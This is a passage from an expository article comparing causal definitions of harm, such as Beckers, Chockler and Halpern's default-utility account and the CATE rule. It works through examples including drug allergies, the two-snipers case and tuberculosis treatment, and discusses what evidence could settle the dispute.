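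Measuring harm against no treatment gives the opposite answer. Researchers who agree that harm deserves extra weight can still disagree about which of two equally effective drugs to use. Defenders of the CATE rule avoid this disagreement because the rule ranks the options in the same order whatever the baseline.

### Harm as falling below a default level

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it rather than some available alternative caused the worse result instead of a better one. "Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not have led to an even worse result.

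The default utility separates harm from a failure to benefit. If a man decides not to give his friend a set of golf clubs, the friend is worse off than he could have been. But the man harms him only if the friend had reason to expect the clubs, for instance because the friend is his caddy and gets a set every season. People may disagree about the right default utility, as they may about the default action, and Beckers and colleagues count this in favour of their definition.

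They object that a default action can hide harm. When a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction, the recommended drug seems the natural default, and compared with that default the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the question is whether the drug itself did harm, so the right comparison is with no treatment, as in the table above, and the definitions can then agree about this patient.

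They do disagree about a case that Richens and colleagues put forward in reply. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. If his officer tries to rescue him, sniper A will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, sniper B will. The officer stays, and sniper B kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues hold that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way.

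The definition with a default utility gives a different result because of how it handles causes. Beckers and colleagues want a heart attack to count as harming a man even if a cannonball would have killed him a moment later, so they allow some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. If we hold fixed that sniper A didn't shoot, and the officer attempts the rescue, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so by this definition the officer's decision caused his death and harmed him. The definition gives the same verdict for strict harm, since a real rescue attempt would have ended no worse than what happened. Most people would blame the snipers, so the case is a difficulty for the definition, though blame and harm aren't the same thing.

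The definitions can also rank treatments differently. In the tuberculosis example, if the default utility is that of having latent tuberculosis, leaving patients untreated harms the one in six who die, because either antibiotic would have given them a better outcome. It harms nobody when no treatment is the default action. A health service that wants to be held accountable for failing to treat would have reason to prefer a default utility, although it would still need to estimate what would have happened to each patient under the alternatives.

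### What would move each side

Part of the dispute is about what people value, which researchers could investigate with a survey. They could ask respondents to choose between two drugs with the same survival rate, one of which sometimes kills. Some respondents would be told that the people it kills would have died of the disease anyway, and others that they would have lived. If this makes no difference to their choices, people simply dislike deaths caused by drugs, and an ordinary utility can give those deaths a lower score. If it does make a difference, defenders of the CATE rule would have to admit that their utility leaves out something patients care about.

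Koch and colleagues point to evidence that people care about what they missed. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received fits both choices, because the odds in the second pair are exactly a quarter of those in the first. A utility that includes regret can fit both, but so can several rival theories. Evidence of how people choose also doesn't establish how a doctor should choose for them.

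Critics of the CATE rule should consider how much risk patients are willing to accept. If most men who understood the 49 and 21 figures asked for the drug, a doctor who refused it would be acting on the doctor's own values. Koch and colleagues hold that statisticians should leave the choice of utility to the decision-maker, but that does not settle whether the decision-maker in medicine is the doctor, the patient or the health service.

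Both sides would welcome a test that shows in advance whom a treatment will hurt. If doctors could detect the allergy to treatment 2, they could give treatment 1 to the 20 patients in a hundred who have the allergy and treatment 2 to the other 80, whom it cures. If treatment 1 works as well in allergic patients as in others, 16 of the 20 would survive, and total survival would rise from 80% to 96% with nobody killed by a drug. Doctors following the CATE rule would make the same choices, because the allergy would then be one of the recorded characteristics.
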